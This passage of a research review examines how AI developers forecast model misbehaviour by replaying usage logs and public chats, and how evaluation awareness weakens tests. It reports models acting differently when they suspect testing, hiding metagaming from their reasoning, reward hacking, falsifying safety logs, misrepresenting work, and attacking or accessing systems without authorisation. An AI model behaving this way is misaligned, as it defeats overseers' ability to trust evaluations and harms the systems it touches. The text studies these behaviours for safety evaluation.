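| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The scheming tests check for strategic deception and sabotage. The last two rows are OpenAI's private tests of question answering and coding. The zeros for the four capability tests are unsurprising because the monitor checked specifically for remarks about alignment tests.

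On all three measures, replays resemble real use far more than they resemble constructed tests. The detector identified constructed tests almost perfectly, but its reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, and it would probably also flag a student who pasted in an AIME problem.

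In each of the 15 scheming tests, the detector recognised at least 99.66% of the transcripts as tests, but in eight of the 15 the monitor found no stated awareness. About 97% of the statements came from one large test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and that subject may have prompted the model to think about evaluation. The pooled figure of 26.8% therefore depends heavily on how many transcripts that test contributed.

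### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily act differently in one. The evidence on this is mixed.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite earlier work in which o3's remarks about being in an alignment test did affect how often it misbehaved. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment that suppressed a model's internal features for fake or suspicious content. The model then misbehaved more and said less often that it was in a test. This result would be expected if suspicion had been restraining the model, but the speaker says questions about causality remain. For example, suppressing those features might also make a model less wary of a suspicious request.

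However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also describes work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. These results can all be true of different models and tests, so a developer can't assume that test awareness is harmless or harmful without checking the model in question.

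Williams and colleagues used monitors to rate how much metagaming affected GPT-5.2's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 72.7 for reward-hacking tests, 50.5 for scheming tests, and 0.05 for replays. These averages partly reflect how common metagaming was, and a monitor can't prove what caused a model's actions by reading its reasoning.

Training can unintentionally make the problem worse. During part of o3's training that covered only capabilities, its stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests. Between the end of that stage and release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test of whether the model would falsify safety logs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for the right reasons or just stopped writing its metagaming down.

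### What a replay could still give away

Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell a test from real use when continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies, so the new model might detect an unfamiliar style or a mistake it would not have made.

In forecasts for GPT-5.4, the model continued conversations from GPT-5.2 and said it was being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 answers, compared with 2.2 in real use. Continuing another model's conversations apparently didn't lead to many more such remarks. But these rates don't count suspicions the model didn't write down, and the two models are closely related, so the result may not hold for less similar ones.

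Models may also suspect a test often in high-stakes situations even if they rarely do on average, because such situations are too rare to affect the average much. This suspicion doesn't always make a replay misleading. If a real user's request seems so strange that the model takes it for a test, the model will probably do the same when the developer replays the request, so the forecast can still be right. Situations that the logs don't contain, such as a model's first chance to misuse a new ability, are harder to test. Someone has to construct them, which can introduce the cues that replays avoid.

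### Replaying an agent's work

Replays are hardest for agents because the files and websites they use may have changed since the original session. One coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each one can read or alter something outside the conversation.

Letting the unreleased model use the live systems would make the test realistic, but the model could then leak private data or delete files, which is the kind of harm the test is meant to detect before release.

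Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools. When the agent ran a command, the simulator wrote the response that the real tool would plausibly have given. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI employees had with Codex, and gave the simulator four additional resources:

- The original session let it return the same result when the new model made the same call, and a plausible variation when the call was similar. It also let it reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. This resource helps less when the new model takes a very different path.
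- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container, let the simulator run many commands and report what actually happened.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other sessions showed it what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services let it look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the added resources and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each resource the researchers tested seemed to help by itself, and the benefits added up.

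This check is stricter than comparing detection rates because the judge sees both versions side by side, but it still depends on how well the judge can tell them apart. The researchers had agents improve the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn over eight rounds, so the simulator may have become good at fooling this judge in particular. The sample also included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. Work that depends on a customer's private database could be much harder to simulate.

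### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI used a similar method before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

Astra also showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Its better record might therefore have come partly from suspecting a test. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had stated awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, but it doesn't rule out unstated awareness. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

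With Sol as the judge this time, the replays passed as real 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers this more informative than the gap between 9.6% and 0.76%, because several models had produced the original sessions. That is a fair objection to the gap, but Sol's judgment is a poor substitute for Astra's, since Astra may notice things that Sol misses. Measuring Astra's stated awareness in its own real coding sessions would show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the simulation.

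The problem was much bigger in constructed tests of Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often stated this awareness and testing lasted only three days. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by Ivanov, Apollo had drawn a similar conclusion about an early version of that model.

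The trend continued in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites OpenAI's system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra while scoring about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean developers are losing ground. This is reasonable, since a good score means less if the model suspected it was being tested. He also thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognize tests unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction goes further than the evidence, especially for replays of ordinary work.

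### Making constructed tests more realistic

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse instead of better. If it thinks nothing real is at stake, it may become careless, and the test could then overstate the danger.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this uncertainty when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside targets during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment, so the attacks could do no real harm. Astra attacked outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to the system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

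Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly spotted a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted out of bounds. A model's belief that it is in a test therefore does not guarantee that its actions are harmless. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much this belief matters.

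Better simulations help to some extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from an improved version of Petri to be less test-like than the original's in 74% of comparisons. This only compares one test with another, so the improved transcripts may still look nothing like real work.

A model can also recognize a test from the situation itself, however realistic the details are. OpenAI gave Astra extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a realistic internal service that it could attack to cheat. Astra never attacked the service, while Sol did in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort. But Astra's reasoning contained a lot of metagaming, largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. OpenAI says testers can treat results from such tests much like results from a contaminated benchmark.

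Testers could combine the two approaches by restoring the files from a real coding session and adding one rare temptation or obstacle. They could then replay the session with and without the addition and compare how aware the model is that it is being tested. If awareness rose sharply only in the altered version, the addition would be revealing the test, and the testers would know to fix it.

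## Public chats as a substitute for private logs

Replaying conversations and auditing live traffic both require usage logs, which belong to the companies whose models need checking. Regulators and universities can send a new model any prompt, but they can't see what people asked the previous model. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its forecasts against real conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI tested whether outsiders could replay WildChat, a public set of chats whose users agreed to publication, instead of private logs. Only a company with private logs could run this test, because it requires comparing the results with the real rates of misbehaviour.

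### Old chats, new models

The researchers drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) each write a new final reply. The chats date from 2023 and 2024, so the earlier replies came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A judge based on GPT-5 checked the new replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic, which they estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

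Replaying old chats can reveal failures in newer models. WildChat's users wrote their messages long before GPT-5.1 existed, but the model's calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate in replays of those chats and in real use.

Williams and colleagues report that forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private chats.

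WildChat also predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time. This is significantly better than guessing, but the predictions were still wrong more than a third of the time. A regulator would learn little from a single comparison about whether a new model lies about its tools more than the last one did.

Across all five models, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65. As with the forecasts from private logs, this is partly because some failures are consistently more common than others. Comparing the forecast and real rankings of the models within each category is a better test. The average rank correlation was 0.57 across 18 categories, so the WildChat forecasts reflect differences between models.

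Sheahan and Carroll also report that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. With a forecast of 10 per 100,000, for example, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to about 110 per 100,000.

Part of the error is sampling noise, since the rarest failures would appear only a few times in the sample. Researchers could reduce this noise by replaying more of WildChat, but that wouldn't help where its users asked for different things than today's users do.

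Sheahan and Carroll call the forecasts surprisingly accurate, which is fair for chats two to three years old. An outsider with no other data would learn from them roughly which failures are common and which are rare. The forecasts are much less useful for deciding whether a new model is safer than the last.

### Grading without the model's reasoning

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, and some of OpenAI's categories depend on it. For example, a reply counts as containing fabricated facts if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. A grader who sees only the reply can't distinguish this from an honest mistake.

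Both publications therefore repeated the grading with the reasoning hidden. These are the average errors for the misalignment categories, which leave out harmful content such as hate:

| | Models | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 2.5× | 3.1× |
| Sheahan and Carroll | The same three, o3 and GPT-5 | 3.6× | 4.0× |

The figures differ because the two analyses cover different sets of models. If each model counts equally, o3 and GPT-5 must have had an average error of about 5.3 with or without the reasoning. This estimate is rough, partly because the lists of categories also differ slightly, but it suggests that the two older models account for most of the difference.

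Hiding the reasoning seems to do only modest harm on average, and the difference for the three newer models was not statistically significant. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as certain. An outside audit should probably report that category separately or leave it out.

A real outside audit could also be less accurate than these figures suggest, because the researchers generated the WildChat replies with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses. An outsider who replayed the chats through the API would be missing some of those systems.

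### Why agent work is harder to forecast

Sheahan and Carroll consider six of their eight misalignment categories especially relevant to agents:

- misrepresenting completed work
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

They report that the raw errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

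That number is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories. An error factor can't be less than 1, so if the six had errors at least 37 times as large as the rest, the average over all eight would be far above 3.6. The two figures must use different measures. The difference may arise because raw ratios become enormous when a sample contains almost no cases. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by adding half a case to each count. A second measure, which allows for chance in small counts, also showed significantly worse forecasts for the six, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

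The weakness fairly clearly comes from the kinds of conversations WildChat contains. About 67% of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. A model can't falsely claim to have run a program's tests if nobody asked it to work on a program. The conversations also date from before people routinely gave chatbots long tasks involving files and tools.

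Even this test probably understates the problem for coding agents, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agent sessions than Codex. Nobody has checked whether any public dataset can be used to predict how an agent like Codex behaves in real use.

### Fifteen models and the agreement with Petri

Companies can't share private logs with competitors, so they can't easily compare their models on the same real conversations. WildChat makes this comparison possible because its conversations are public. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts through the API to 15 models from four laboratories, including OpenAI. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They gave it no list of categories, because companies disagree about what a model should be allowed to say.

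The researchers compared the results with scores from Anthropic's Petri, which uses simulated scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception, help with misuse, or attempts to undermine oversight. Eleven models had results on both tests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Moving one model by two places would make the rankings identical.

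This is surprising because WildChat contains ordinary requests and Petri's scenarios are entirely synthetic. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right.

A more hopeful possibility is that ordinary chats reveal a model's general tendency to behave well or badly, and that this tendency also affects what the model does when the stakes are high. If so, an outsider could learn something about the risk of deception from an easily collected sample of everyday requests.

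The other explanation is that both tests mostly measure common, minor failures. A model can lose points on Petri for making things up, following instructions badly or refusing harmless requests, and these faults could decide its overall rank. The two tests would then agree even if neither measured rare, serious misbehaviour well.

The WildChat score is open to this problem because it counts every flagged reply equally. Suppose one model gives slightly overconfident answers to 5% of requests, and another does so for only 1% but also seriously deceives the user in 0.1%. The second model would look almost five times as good, even though about ten of its replies to 10,000 prompts would contain serious deception.

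Separating Petri's scores by type of behaviour would help decide between the explanations. If WildChat still matched a ranking based only on deception and undermining oversight, the hopeful explanation would become much more likely. If the match disappeared, the agreement would have come mainly from everyday faults.

Release dates could also explain part of the agreement, since both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time. Even two unrelated qualities would rank the models in much the same order if both improved with each generation. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be more informative.

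### An OpenAI judge for OpenAI models

Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favored models from its own company when it graded them. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, and the order of the 15 models hardly changed. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.971, and only 5 of 105 pairs of models switched order.

This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge, but it is weak evidence against favouritism, because o3 is also an OpenAI model. In K-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to favour another OpenAI model as well as itself. Two judges from the same company could share a bias and still agree almost perfectly.

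The match with Petri is better evidence, since Anthropic developed that test. A strong bias towards OpenAI's models would probably have changed the order of the 11 shared models. Bias could still have made the gaps between companies larger or smaller without changing the order. Using a judge from a third company, or human grades for a few hundred replies, would test for bias more directly.

### What withheld examples can change

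WildChat can help outsiders estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary chats, but they need evidence from inside a company to judge its safeguards.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. The three reviewers work at METR and had the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

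Someone who read only the public report might therefore have reached the same conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much. This matters for later models because limited ability will be less reassuring as models improve, so the same conclusion would depend more on monitoring.

This was a fairly light review of one document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. In October 2026 the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

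Greater access doesn't necessarily mean the public learns more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have to trust much of the reasoning behind such judgments.

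In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators do careful work. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Users' privacy is a further reason to withhold the raw text of usage logs, but it rarely justifies withholding rates of misbehaviour or descriptions of how the company measured them.

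Preparing records for outsiders can also reveal a company's mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. These transcripts came mostly from tests and training rather than customers' use, but a company could overlook part of its usage logs in the same way.

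### Better data for outsiders

The most direct improvement would be a newer WildChat that includes agents. Sheahan and Carroll call for public data with long contexts, tools and work that spans several sessions. Researchers could again offer free access in return for consent, but agents cost much more to run than chatbots. At $10 per session, roughly what several leading models cost per CursorBench task, 100,000 sessions would cost $1 million.

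Consent would also be harder to get, because an agent may read an employer's code or a colleague's messages, which the user often has no right to publish. Sessions on open-source projects would avoid much of this problem, because the code is already public. Researchers could use the resulting dataset to test coding agents, but would learn little from it about how agents handle legal work or someone's personal email.

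Companies could also make public data more useful by checking it against their private logs, as OpenAI did, and publishing the size of the error in each category. Suppose that, for three models in a row, fabricated facts appear in about 100 of every 100,000 answers in WildChat replays and about 300 of every 100,000 in real use. An outsider who measured 150 for the next model could multiply by three and forecast 450. The company would have to reveal only the ratio, not any conversations. It would need to repeat the check regularly, because the ratio could change as usage changed.

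A ratio from OpenAI may not apply to other companies' models. WildChat's users talked to older OpenAI models, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether the data predict how other companies' models behave as well. They encourage other laboratories to run the same check.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI set a precedent for this kind of cooperation when they took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from agents used inside the companies. An evaluator with similar access could run the same public chats and graders at all four companies, compare the results with each company's real rates, and publish the errors side by side. Outsiders would then know which companies' models they could test reliably with public chats.
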